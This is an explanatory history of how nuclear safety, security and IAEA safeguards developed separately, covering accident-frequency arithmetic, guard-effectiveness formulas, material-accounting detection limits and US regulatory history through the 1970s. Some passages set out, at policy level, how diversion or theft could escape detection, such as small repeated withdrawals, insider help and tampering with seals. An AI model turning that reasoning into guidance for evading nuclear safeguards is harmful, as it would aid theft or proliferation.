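# How nuclear safety, security and safeguards were separated and later brought together

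## What safety, security and safeguards each guard against

Nuclear safety, security and safeguards are the three sets of rules that govern civil nuclear installations, from power reactors to the plants that make and reprocess their fuel. Safety rules deal with accidents, and security rules deal with theft and sabotage. Safeguards are international checks on whether a government is diverting its own civil nuclear material to weapons. The three developed under separate laws and treaties, in separate institutions, and for decades the people who worked in one had little contact with those in the others. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators and plant operators have tried to manage safety and security together, and in some cases all three. Their experience is now also compared with work on artificial intelligence, where one group of researchers tries to make AI systems pursue the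 intended aims and another tries to protect those systems from theft and tampering.

Two organisations recur throughout this history, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The IAEA, which governments set up in Vienna in 1957, works on safety, security and safeguards. Its statute charges it with promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy, developing safety standards and applying safeguards, as the IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023) recounts. It also issues non-binding guidance on security. Licensing reactors and shutting them down is left to national regulators such as the NRC, which took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975 and oversees both safety and security at commercial plants. IAEA safeguards reached some 190 states in 2024, but in the five nuclear-weapon states that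 belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty they cover only selected facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. Because the United States is one of those five, the operator of an American reactor may never meet an IAEA inspector, though it deals with the NRC constantly.

### Who or what does the harm

Sanders, Pope and colleagues (2015), in *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)*, distinguish the three fields by who or what causes the harm. The cause is unintended events for safety, people acting outside any government for security, and states for safeguards.

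Safety guards against events that nobody intended. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) lists earthquakes, tornadoes, floods, broken pipes, fires, failed power supplies, and people who apply a procedure wrongly. Security guards against people who mean harm. The agency's definition includes theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer, and it applies to radioactive substances in general as well as to material for bombs. Safeguards guard against diversion by the state itself. For most countries, the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines diversion as removing nuclear material from peaceful activities to make explosives "or for purposes unknown". The last phrase means that inspectors do not have to find a bomb or prove that anyone intends to build one.

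A reprocessing plant needs safety, security and safeguards. Its workers chop up used reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium from the waste. Safety guards against accidents such as a leaking tank or a fire. Security guards against theft, whether by an armed gang that breaks in for the plutonium or a technician who carries it out a little at a time. Only safeguards guard against the government ordering the plant's managers to set plutonium aside for a weapons programme and falsify the books, because the plant's security guards would then be working for the wrongdoer.

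When nuclear material is missing, it may not be clear at first whether the problem is one of safety, security or safeguards. Suppose the annual stocktaking comes out 8 kg of plutonium short. A safety engineer would look for plutonium left in pipes and filters, where residue is hard to measure. A police officer would look for signs of theft, and an international inspector would look for signs that the state had diverted it.

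In older American usage, "safeguards" also covers protection against theft and sabotage, which the IAEA calls security. The older sense survives in official language. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Nuclear Security*, withhold some results of a study of one American plant's guard force because those results contain "safeguards information", though the study had nothing to do with international inspection.

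### Why reactors and fuel plants raise different fears

The main concern with a power reactor is sabotage. Its core holds a very large stock of radioactive material, and the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so someone who disabled the cooling could cause a large release. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, write that the potential for such a release is why states and operators make protecting power plants a high priority.

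The fuel is much less attractive to a thief or a bomb-maker. Fresh fuel is usually low enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Used fuel contains plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive fission products, and separating the plutonium takes a reprocessing plant. Fuel also comes in large assemblies that inspectors can identify and count individually. The IAEA makes an exception for reactors that burn fresh mixed oxide fuel, because that fuel contains unirradiated plutonium.

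Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce material fit for a weapon. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, and the same process that makes reactor fuel can make weapons material if it continues. A reprocessing plant produces plutonium free of fission products. In both, the material moves as gas, liquid or powder, which nobody can count piece by piece. Regulators therefore worry more about theft and diversion at these plants than at a reactor, although a state could secretly make plutonium by placing undeclared uranium targets in a reactor.

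The IAEA expresses these differences in two figures for each material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. Conversion time is how long it would take to turn the material into metal weapon parts, assuming the builders already have the necessary workshops and have tested them.

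| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| High enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide or fresh mixed oxide fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

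The agency classes plutonium and high enriched uranium as "direct use" materials, and low enriched uranium as "indirect use" because it needs more enrichment before it can be used in a weapon.

Security officials use a separate scale. Its highest level, Category I, begins at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as Case Lackner and Kara note. An operator must therefore give the strictest protection to as little as 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the amount that a safeguards inspector regards as enough for one bomb.

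### Safety: accidents per reactor-year

Engineers guard against accidents with defence in depth, which means building protection in successive layers so that if one fails, the next still works. The IAEA describes the layers in order as preventing trouble, detecting it early and acting on it, limiting the damage, and having an emergency plan ready in case everything else fails. In a reactor, that means sound pipes, automatic shutdown and emergency pumps, a containment building of steel and reinforced concrete, and arrangements to evacuate people nearby. Security planners apply the same principle with fences, locked doors and armed guards, and they also benefit from some of the safety layers, such as the containment building, which keeps attackers out as well as confining radiation.

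Layers make it possible to put a number on accidents. In a probabilistic safety assessment, analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that each layer then fails. The unit is the reactor-year, one reactor running for one year. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, that the emergency pumps then fail one time in 100, and that the operators fail to bring in a backup supply one time in ten. This sequence damages the core with a frequency of

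0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001,

or once in a million reactor-years. The analysts repeat the exercise for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results. If the total came to one in 100,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 400 such reactors would damage a core about once in 250 years. At one in 10,000 the interval shrinks to 25 years, within the working life of the people who run the plants.

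Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if each one takes account of what has already failed. If a flood disables the pumps and the backup supply together, "one in 100, then one in ten" no longer applies, and analysts have to treat the flood as a single event with its own frequency. Sabotage is even harder to include, because someone who knows the plant would break the pipe and then deliberately disable both the pumps and the backup. The IAEA distinguishes security from safety by this intent, defining security events as the result of deliberate acts by people who mean to get round the protection.

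### Security: the odds against a chosen attacker

Security planners therefore start by defining the attacker. The regulator or another state authority writes a description, called a design basis threat, that specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills. The operator must then show that the site's fences, alarms and guards would defeat them. It does not have to show this for a stronger attacker.

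The usual measure of success is the product of two probabilities. The IAEA, in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), defines the probability of interruption as the chance that the guards reach the attackers before they finish. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that the guards then stop them or make them give up. Matter (2007), in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from a training course, writes the rule as

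P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Interruption depends on time. Suppose the guards need five minutes to reach a store of plutonium. An intruder climbs a fence whose sensors have a 50% chance of giving him away, with eight minutes of work still ahead of him. He then forces a door whose alarm has an 80% chance of catching him, with six minutes to go. Last he opens the vault, where the alarm is almost perfect but only two minutes remain. The vault alarm is useless, since the guards would arrive three minutes late. The door is what the course calls the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time. Both useful alarms fail together with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability of interruption is 0.9. If guards who arrive in time win eight fights out of ten, the defence succeeds with probability

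0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The other 28% consists of 10% in which the guards come too late or not at all and 18% in which they arrive in time but lose. Better sensors would help with the 10%, and better-armed guards with the 18%. In the course, a site's score is the score of its worst path. If another way in, perhaps over a roof, had a probability of interruption of 0.6, the site would score 0.48, no matter how well the door was protected.

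This calculation is less reliable than it looks. Matter's slides call a quick version of it "now-discredited" but keep it for the classroom because it is fast. That version estimates interruption from a model of paths and neutralisation from a crude count of fighters, weapons and arrival times, then multiplies the two, even though they may not describe the same fight. An alarm at the fence gives guards time to take up good positions, while an alarm at the door may bring them in late and a few at a time. In practice, analysts write a detailed attack scenario, then test it with computer simulations and force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking team takes on the real guards.

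For a study by Pickrell and colleagues, the contractor RhinoCorps built a computer model of the Monticello nuclear plant in the United States and simulated attacks on it, with a probability for every sighting and every shot. The recommended method includes detection in the simulation, so the result is not multiplied by a separate interruption figure. To allow for the limited number of trials, *n*, the result is instead multiplied by 1 − 1/(2√*n*). A defence that won all 250 runs of a scenario would score 96.8%. For fewer than 33 trials, as when an operator relies on live exercises, the formula is (wins + 0.5)/(trials + 1). Three wins in three exercises therefore yield 87.5%, which the operator must still multiply by the chance of detection. Pickrell and colleagues want the NRC to set a minimum score, above which operators who chose this method could change their defences without a lengthy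 review.

Their corrections account for luck but cannot make up for a badly chosen attack scenario. At Monticello, the plant's owner, Xcel Energy, supplied both the attack scenarios and the defence plan. The study also left out the likelihood and consequences of an attack, so its scores apply only if someone attacks in the way the scenario describes.

The method is even harder to apply to insiders. An insider is a person with authorised access who carries out a malicious act or helps others to do so, and Matter includes one in every design basis threat. A fence sensor does not detect an employee who enters with a pass. If an insider switched off the door alarm in the example above, the probability of interruption would drop from 0.9 to 0.5 and the score from 0.72 to 0.40. Analysts can account for this kind of collusion by lowering the detection figures, but for an employee who acts alone,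 the course relies on worksheets and judgement. The IAEA recommends that evaluators examine a plant's material accounts together with its physical defences, because daily checks and a rule that two people must always be present may catch a gradual theft that gates would miss.

### Safeguards: the plutonium that nobody can find

International inspectors have no guards, and the state they are checking owns the plant, so they can only try to detect a diversion soon enough for other governments to act, and hope that the risk of discovery deters it. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group expressed this aim as four quantities: the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 the group proposed numbers for them as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

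The basic method is a stocktaking. For each period the plant operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the answer with what is physically there at the end. The IAEA calls the difference material unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock.

A plant that began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 8,000 kg, shipped 7,900 kg and finished with 590 kg on hand would have 10 kg unaccounted for. At an ordinary reactor, where fuel comes in countable assemblies, this difference should be zero, and any other figure suggests a mistake or deliberate removal. At a plant that handles liquids and powders, it is almost never zero, even when everyone is honest, because every measurement carries some error. It can also be negative, meaning the plant measured more plutonium than its records account for.

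Inspectors must therefore decide how large a shortfall deserves an alarm. Let σ stand for the standard deviation of the measurement error over the whole balance, and assume that the errors follow the usual bell curve. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of honest years, they must set the alarm at 1.645σ, since chance alone carries the result above that level 5% of the time. Now suppose that someone removes an amount *L*. The results will scatter around *L* instead of around zero. To have a 95% chance of passing the alarm level, *L* must lie another 1.645σ above it:

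*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect by accounting is thus about 3.3 standard deviations. The IAEA expects an error of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation is then 80 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities. Inspectors would miss a diversion of half that amount half the time. A diversion of 8 kg, enough for one bomb, would raise the alarm in about 6% of cases, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

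The agency based its 1% figure on operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may measure more accurately. Even with half the error, the smallest detectable loss would be about 130 kg. More frequent stocktaking would also help, since less plutonium passes through the plant between balances. To detect a loss of 8 kg at 1% error, the operator would have to take stock about every 11 days, or 33 times a year. But if inspectors kept the 5% false-alarm rate for each balance, and the errors were independent, a plant with nothing missing would have about an 80% chance of at least one false alarm every year. A state willing to wait could also take a few hundred grams at a time.

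For these reasons inspectors add seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit, and a camera records whether a cask left the hall. Neither requires measuring plutonium to a fraction of a percent. The IAEA lists several ways a determined state could counter these measures too, such as tampering with the equipment, replacing missing items with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Careful accounts at a declared plant also can't reveal a secret plant elsewhere, so inspectors have to look for secret plants by other means.

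### Why nobody can add the results

A plant might have a core-damage frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years, a security score of 0.72 and a 95% chance that inspectors would notice a large diversion. These figures cannot be combined into a single level of protection. The first is an accident frequency, while the security score is a probability that applies only once an attack has begun and does not reflect how often attacks begin.

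The IAEA's safety group wrote in 2010 that the acceptable risk is presumably the same whether an accident or an attack causes the release. To check a plant against that principle, a regulator would need to know how often the attack in the design basis threat will come. With a score of 0.72, the guards would lose 28% of fights. If every loss damaged the core and such an attack came once in 1,000 reactor-years, sabotage would damage the core 28 times as often as accidents do at this plant. If the attack came once in a million reactor-years, accidents would damage the core about 36 times as often as sabotage. The comparison depends on a rate that nobody can measure and that changes, because attackers can see a strong defence and go elsewhere.

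The safeguards figure is also conditional: it measures the chance of detecting, rather than preventing, the removal of a given amount of plutonium by a state. The guards in the security example keep the plutonium in place, whereas an inspector who finds 260 kg missing has succeeded even though it has already been taken. The harm is also different, since the danger is a government obtaining a weapon rather than radiation spreading over neighbouring towns. A regulator therefore has to use judgement to decide whether the next million dollars should go to pumps, guards or better measuring equipment.

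## 1946 to 2000: three sets of law and three professions

In 1946 the United States had little need for separate rules for nuclear safety, security and safeguards, because its government owned nearly everything they would have covered. Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, all fissionable material and the plants that made bomb components, and it kept private companies out. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and run reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this change more to the cold war than to a need for electricity, since officials feared that the Soviet Union would win friends abroad by offering nuclear power first. The AEC kept its weapons work and took on two new, conflicting tasks, promoting the industry and regulating it.

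As nuclear technology spread to companies and other countries, lawmakers dealt with its dangers one at a time. France joined Euratom, the European nuclear treaty with its own inspectors, in 1957. It set up a safety licensing regime in 1963 and passed its main law on protecting nuclear material in 1980. It put a different authority in charge of each subject, as Vial recounts in *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* (2021).

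### Safeguards: help in return for a promise

A country that buys a reactor also acquires a means of making plutonium, so the governments that founded the IAEA attached a condition to nuclear help. Under Article II of the agency's Statute, in force since July 1957, the agency must ensure "so far as it is able" that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. This bound few countries at first. Coleman points out in *International Safeguards Against Non-Government Nuclear Theft*, a legal study from the mid-1970s, that a state could join the agency without accepting any inspections. Inspectors gained access mostly through separate contracts between a supplier, a buyer and the agency. By 1972 there were 49 safeguards agreements outside the later treaty system, and the United States was a party to 21 of these three-way contracts. These contracts covered particular reactors and fuel, so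 a country could keep a home-built plant outside them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, concluded in 1968 and in force from March 1970, shifted the focus of safeguards from individual shipments to whole states. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear work. Suppliers promised to sell certain nuclear items to countries without nuclear weapons, members or not, only under safeguards. In 1971 the IAEA published a model for the agreements that members without nuclear weapons had to sign, and it became the basis of comprehensive safeguards agreements. The model set the aim of timely detection, from which the agency later derived its significant quantities. By March 1975, 44 states had concluded agreements, but the technical work lagged behind the law, and no enrichment plant was yet under IAEA safeguards.

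Coleman asked whether this system could also catch thieves. The model agreement leaves a little room for this, since a theft would fit its phrase about diversion "for purposes unknown", but under the treaty states accept inspection "for the exclusive purpose" of checking their own promises. The penalties do not suit theft either. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency reports it to the United Nations, and publicity and pressure are supposed to make it comply. Such pressure would be of little use after a gang stole plutonium, because the government would already be as alarmed as its neighbours and the gang is not a member of the United Nations.

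Coleman also thinks accounting works better against states than against thieves. A government that wants an arsenal needs a lot of material and time to work on it, which gives inspectors something to find. Criminals or terrorists could make a credible threat with a few kilograms taken in a single raid, and an audit afterwards would only confirm the loss.

Safeguards continued to develop as a check on governments. In the 1990s, after inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA asked states to accept an additional protocol that widened what they must declare. The French version, signed in 1998, requires information from anyone who has, or intends to have, an activity linked to the nuclear fuel cycle, even if no nuclear material is present. This helped inspectors look for hidden plants but left physical security to the state.

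### Safety: a national matter until Chernobyl

When governments approved the IAEA's Statute in 1956, no international agreement on nuclear safety existed, and most governments thought none was needed. The agency could write safety standards, but each country decided whether and how to apply them.

The American system shows how national control worked. A company that wanted to build a reactor first sent the AEC a safety analysis, which the AEC's staff and a committee of outside experts in reactor technology reviewed. If both were satisfied that the company could build and run such a plant without undue risk to the public, the AEC issued a construction permit, often with technical questions still open. The company had to settle these before it received a licence to load fuel and operate. Because so many designs were untried, the AEC could not write one standard for all of them and judged each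 case separately. Walker and Wellock quote the chairman of the expert committee telling Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

Critics doubted that an agency with a duty to promote nuclear power could judge it fairly. In 1974 Congress voted to hand regulation to the NRC, which had no duty to promote the industry. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had already occurred elsewhere, but nobody had put the reports together and passed them on. After the accident, the NRC required stricter training, placed at least two resident inspectors at every site and set up a new office to study reports from operating plants.

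All this remained an American matter, but the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, led to international agreements. On 26 April 1986 operators at the plant switched off safety systems for a test and lost control of the reactor, which exploded. It had no containment building to hold the radioactivity back, and a plume spread across much of Europe. Governments could no longer maintain that a reactor concerned only the country that licensed it. Within months they agreed two conventions, one obliging states to warn others of an accident whose radiation might cross a border, the other arranging help for the country concerned. Two more followed in the 1990s. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers power plants, and the Joint Convention covers used fuel and radioactive waste. Under both, states report on their own performance and question one another at regular meetings, but none of the four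 conventions gives the IAEA power to shut down a reactor.

### Security: advice about theft

International work on nuclear security began with the fear that someone other than a government would steal material for a bomb. In March 1972 the IAEA convened a panel of experts, whose recommendations became known as the "Grey Book" because of their cover. The panel recommended physical barriers, badges that are hard to forge, patrols inside and outside the plant, guards for shipments and plans for recovering stolen material. In 1975 the agency issued a revised version as INFCIRC/225, and states still use later revisions of it as their main reference on physical protection. The 1975 text covered only the theft of nuclear material in use, storage and transport, and its recovery, and later revisions added sabotage.

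Both documents were advisory. The first binding treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, took effect in 1987 and set strict requirements only for international transport, where the level of protection depended on how useful the material would be in a weapon. For material in domestic use or storage, it recognised the need for protection but did not specify how states should provide it. Obligations were easiest to agree on for transport because one state's security plainly depended on another's. Coleman had noted in the 1970s that a cargo might be in a third country that had no agreement with the IAEA, while the exporter or importer was responsible for it. A 2005 amendment extended the convention to domestic facilities.

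Hospital and industrial radiation sources received even less attention. Officials assumed that the risk of a dangerous dose would deter anyone from stealing a strong source, and they treated lost sources as a radiation safety problem. According to the IAEA's advisers, this view changed only with the rise in terrorism after the 1990s.

| Treaty | Main field | Agreed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | Safeguards and safety standards | 1956 | 1957 |
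| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Safeguards | 1968 | 1970 |
| Early Notification Convention | Safety | 1986 | 1986 |
| Assistance Convention | Safety | 1986 | 1987 |
| Physical Protection Convention | Security | 1979 | 1987 |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Safety | 1994 | 1996 |
| Joint Convention | Safety | 1997 | 2001 |

### America relies on the price of uranium

The AEC had faced the problem of theft much earlier. Under the 1954 Act the government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in private plants and leased it to the companies that ran them. In 1955 the commissioners discussed how closely these companies should have to guard it. Harold Price, a senior official who later directed the AEC's regulatory staff, thought detailed rules were unnecessary. He told the commissioners that the material was "more valuable than gold" and that companies would look after it as banks look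 after gold (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). The AEC charged its licensees heavily for any loss and required them to keep records. It did not require them to have guards or controlled areas, although it required both of the contractors that ran its own plants.

This arrangement lasted ten years. In 1965 AEC inspectors visited the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation's fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, and found that the plant had been losing unusual amounts of enriched uranium for eight years. Some had stuck to pipes and filters, blown out of vents or left on workers' shoes. After allowing for these losses, the inspectors still could not account for nearly 100 kg, enough for six bombs. The AEC thought the most likely explanation was careless work and bad bookkeeping. Some people in government and industry suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel. Repeated inspections produced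 no evidence of this, but the AEC could not rule it out.

The company paid a penalty of more than a million dollars, as the rules provided. The rules were flawed because a fine compensates the owner for the price of uranium, which has nothing to do with the damage a bomb would cause. A buyer who wanted a bomb might also gladly pay more than the market rate. As uranium became cheaper, the fines gave companies less incentive to prevent losses. In 1971 the head of the AEC's safeguards division complained that plant managers were content to lose 1 to 2% of their material because finding it would cost more.

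In 1966 the AEC asked a panel under Ralph Lumb, the director of a nuclear research centre in Buffalo, to review its safeguards. The panel reported in March 1967 and recommended fences, locks, vaults and guards at private plants, better records, heavier criminal penalties and inspectors who would each stay at one site. The AEC followed much of this advice. It began to require locks, alarms and restricted access wherever a licensee held more than a set amount of material. In July 1967 it placed resident inspectors at three fuel factories and at the reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, but it later kept them only at West Valley because it was short of staff.

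Walker remarks that guarding this material was "not a question of reactor safety". The AEC accordingly set up a new division for nuclear materials within the regulatory staff, and a second new office to develop policy for both domestic and international safeguards. American officials at this time therefore distinguished less sharply than the IAEA between thieves and foreign governments. They used the word "safeguards" for measures against both, and some of the same people worked on both. The missing uranium at Apollo shows why, since the suspected thief was a foreign government.

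### Turkey Point and the rule about enemies

By 1967 the AEC was firmly concerned with theft but not with military attack on reactors, and that year it turned its practice of leaving such attacks out of consideration into a rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, described the background in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). Early in 1966 the Florida Power & Light Company had applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, asked to take part in the hearing. He feared that Cuba might bomb the reactors, and he wanted the company to show that they could withstand an attack. He argued that the relevant question was how likely an attack would be between 1970 and 2011, when the reactors would be running, rather than how likely it looked in 1967.

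Siegel had identified a real difficulty. A designer fixes the thickness of a wall once, for forty years, while enemies and their weapons change. The AEC drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It gave three reasons for leaving enemy attack out of licensing:

- Nobody could predict the form of an attack accurately enough to design a civilian plant against it.
- Defending the country was by long tradition the work of the armed forces, and all citizens shared the risk.
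- Much of the relevant information was secret, and a public hearing was a bad place to discuss the rest.

The commission added that a reactor's containment building and rapid shutdown systems might well help protect against an attack, even though engineers had designed them for accidents.

The hearing board let Siegel take part but stopped him from questioning witnesses about attacks. The AEC had approved a draft rule on 9 February 1967, the day before the board first discussed his request, and it adopted the rule on 19 September. Under the rule, section 50.13 of the federal nuclear regulations (NRC, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 1967), a reactor applicant need not provide design features or other measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". In *Malevolent Acts and Nuclear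 Power*, a law review article of the mid-1970s, Deinken writes that Siegel's case prompted the rule. His request may have led the commission to act sooner, but the AEC said that it was only writing down what it had always done, and it adopted the rule almost a year before the court's decision.

Siegel argued his own appeal and lost on 6 August 1968. The judges found that Congress had given the AEC unusually wide discretion, and that nothing in the 1954 Act obliged the agency to consider enemy attack. They thought that requiring every applicant to prove a plant safe from foreign enemies for its whole life would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. They read the Act's phrase about public health and safety as referring to industrial accidents, and its phrase about "the common defense and security" as referring to such things as keeping nuclear material from loss or diversion and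 keeping secrets from disloyal people. An applicant had to prove a plant secure against "his own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against enemy attack.

The exemption was a sensible answer to Siegel's bombers. A utility cannot run an air defence system, and a power station is in the same position as a dam or a refinery. The problem was the words "or other person". In April 1974 an AEC appeal board considered a plant belonging to the New York utility Consolidated Edison. Deinken reports that the board read the exemption to mean that designers need not plan for any malevolent attack, whatever the attackers' allegiance. The board thought that doing more would turn plants into armed camps. The AEC still expected operators to guard against what it called industrial sabotage, and required fences, locks and intrusion alarms for that purpose. But the exemption, which the AEC had defended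 by pointing to the full range of modern weapons, now also excused engineers from considering half a dozen intruders with explosives, even though a better plant layout might have been a practicable defence against them.

### Hijackers, students and armed guards

By then the half-dozen intruders had become easier to imagine. In October 1970 someone threatened to destroy Orlando, Florida, with a hydrogen bomb unless the city paid $1 million. An air force officer who saw the drawing enclosed with the threat said the bomb would probably work. The city had the money ready when the police traced the threat to a 14-year-old science student. In September 1972 terrorists murdered Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. Two months later three hijackers circled the government's nuclear complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in an airliner and threatened to crash into it, and the plant stopped work. Coleman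 repeats a magazine report that at least one airliner hijacked to Cuba had been carrying enough nuclear material for a bomb, and that neither the hijackers nor the Cubans noticed it.

The AEC worried more about stolen material than about damaged reactors. A study it commissioned in 1968 called sabotage that could endanger the public "virtually incredible", because a saboteur would need the motive to harm many people, detailed knowledge of the plant and a way to disable many components at once. Deinken objected that the study considered only a person acting alone. He argued that a group could divide the skills and the work, and that the result could be as bad as the worst accident, which a draft AEC study in 1974 estimated would cause 2,300 deaths. He nevertheless agreed that theft was the more likely danger, especially while material was being transported by road.

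New transport and plant rules took effect in December 1973. Licensees holding weapons-usable material had to provide barriers, alarms, armed guards and a link to the police. A lorry carrying it needed two people on board and had to be specially built or have an armed escort. Passenger aircraft could carry no more than 20 grams of plutonium without special permission. A company could still move up to 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium by other means without special protection, although the strictest international category now begins at those amounts.

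Within five months, five outside specialists called the regulations "entirely inadequate" in a study for the AEC. They warned that terrorist groups were becoming better armed and organised, that information about bomb design was spreading, and that more and more people had worked with the materials. Senator Abraham Ribicoff made parts of the study public in April 1974. That year the AEC proposed stronger rules, including the first detailed set for power reactors, and the NRC completed the reactor rule in 1977.

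Under the new requirements, an applicant had to submit a security plan only when it requested an operating licence, by which time the buildings were already standing. Deinken thought this was the system's main weakness. A 1973 industry standard gave examples of inexpensive design measures, such as keeping openings to a minimum, shaping the ground so that guards have a clear view, and routing vital pipes and cables carefully. These measures are hard to add after construction. By then the AEC would also hesitate to insist on changes, because the owner had already spent so much and each month's delay cost between $1 million and $5 million. Deinken wanted the regulator to consider attacks before it allowed construction, just as a federal court had ordered it in 1971 to consider environmental damage.

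### Why the fields stayed apart

The simplest reason is that the work differed. Calculations of accident frequency, guard performance and measurement error have almost nothing in common, so expertise in one was of little use in the others.

The state also plays a different part in each field. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the state is under suspicion and has to let outsiders check its plants, because its promise is worth little otherwise. In security, the state is responsible for protection and wants to keep the details from outsiders. Coleman saw this secrecy as the main obstacle to an international system against theft. Good physical protection depends on police intelligence, which no government would share with a body of more than a hundred members. The IAEA did not want to become an international police force, and opened its 1972 recommendations by stressing that protection was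 a national matter. In safety, governments guarded their independence just as firmly until the Chernobyl accident contaminated farmland in other countries.

The three fields also differ in how much they keep secret. Safety improves when people publish their mistakes, and the scattered warnings before Three Mile Island show what can happen when they don't. But a published account of a security weakness can help an attacker as well as other plants. Vial describes transparency as the key word of French safety law, under which the public can follow a project from first plans to dismantling. French security work, by contrast, requires confidentiality. The AEC had taken the same position on security in the Turkey Point case, when it declined to discuss attacks at a public hearing. Safeguards fall between the two, since IAEA inspectors need access to a plant's records but must keep them confidential.

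Safety, security and safeguards also drew on different professions. The outside committee that advised the AEC on reactors was made up of experts in reactor technology. Lumb's safeguards panel drew on the nuclear industry and on law and accounting firms. The 1973 rules created work for armed guards and for people who could deal with the police, which suited former police officers and soldiers. International safeguards needed inspectors who could measure uranium and diplomats who could negotiate their access. In France, the authority that accompanies those inspectors reports to the prime minister and works with the foreign ministry. A defence official in the energy ministry is responsible for security, and an independent commission is responsible for safety.

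### Separate, but never entirely

Safety, security and safeguards were not completely separate in this period. The IAEA's safety and security advisers say in a joint 2023 report that safety and security have both been "considered from the start" of peaceful nuclear work, and there is evidence for this. Early cooperation agreements between governments included requirements to protect material from theft, and the AEC was discussing theft in 1955, before any large American power reactor was running.

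Safety and security had both been considered for decades, but the chairs of the same advisory groups write in their foreword that work on the two has mostly gone on independently. Early attention to security went mainly to the theft of uranium and plutonium, and much less to the sabotage of reactors, where safety and security overlap most.

The NRC is a better counterexample. When Congress created the agency, it included an Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards, using "safeguards" in its older American sense. From 1975, one director was therefore responsible for preventing both accidents with nuclear material and theft of it. Congress did this deliberately, after a Senate report criticized the AEC for giving safeguards less attention than reactor safety and called for the two to have equal standing. But having the same director did not require safety and safeguards specialists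 to review the same designs. A different office licensed power reactors, and the 1974 law did not specify at what stage anyone had to consider sabotage.

Even so, the division of labour was arguably reasonable. A thief was most likely to target a fuel plant or a lorry, while the worst accident would happen at a reactor, so specialists could divide the field without constantly meeting. The two great accidents of the period, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, began with faults and human error, and better guards would not have prevented either. In 2021 Vial, who was deputy head of the French safeguards authority, still saw no use for a formal link between safety and safeguards, because operators already send the IAEA and Euratom the design details that inspectors need, in a set format, and repeating them in the safety application would only add paperwork. Her example is hard to fault, although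 as an official of one of three separate authorities she had an interest in the arrangement.

The case is much weaker for safety and security at reactors. An intruder who wants to cause a radioactive release has to disable the pumps, valves and power supplies that safety engineers installed, and those engineers know best which combinations of failures would lead to one. Under the AEC's rules, they had no duty to consider what a hostile person could do with that knowledge. So when the NRC issued its reactor security rule in 1977, operators had to add guards, locks and alarms to buildings that engineers had designed with accidents in mind.

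## 1977 to 2000: locked doors at American reactors

The 1977 rule required the companies that ran American reactors to guard against sabotage by a small group of trained attackers, armed with automatic weapons and explosives and possibly helped by someone on the staff, and against sabotage by a single employee in any position. Some plants were far from meeting this standard. Auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks federal agencies for Congress, had found one plant whose main defence was an eight-foot fence topped with barbed wire, and another that put guards on duty after as little as four hours' training.

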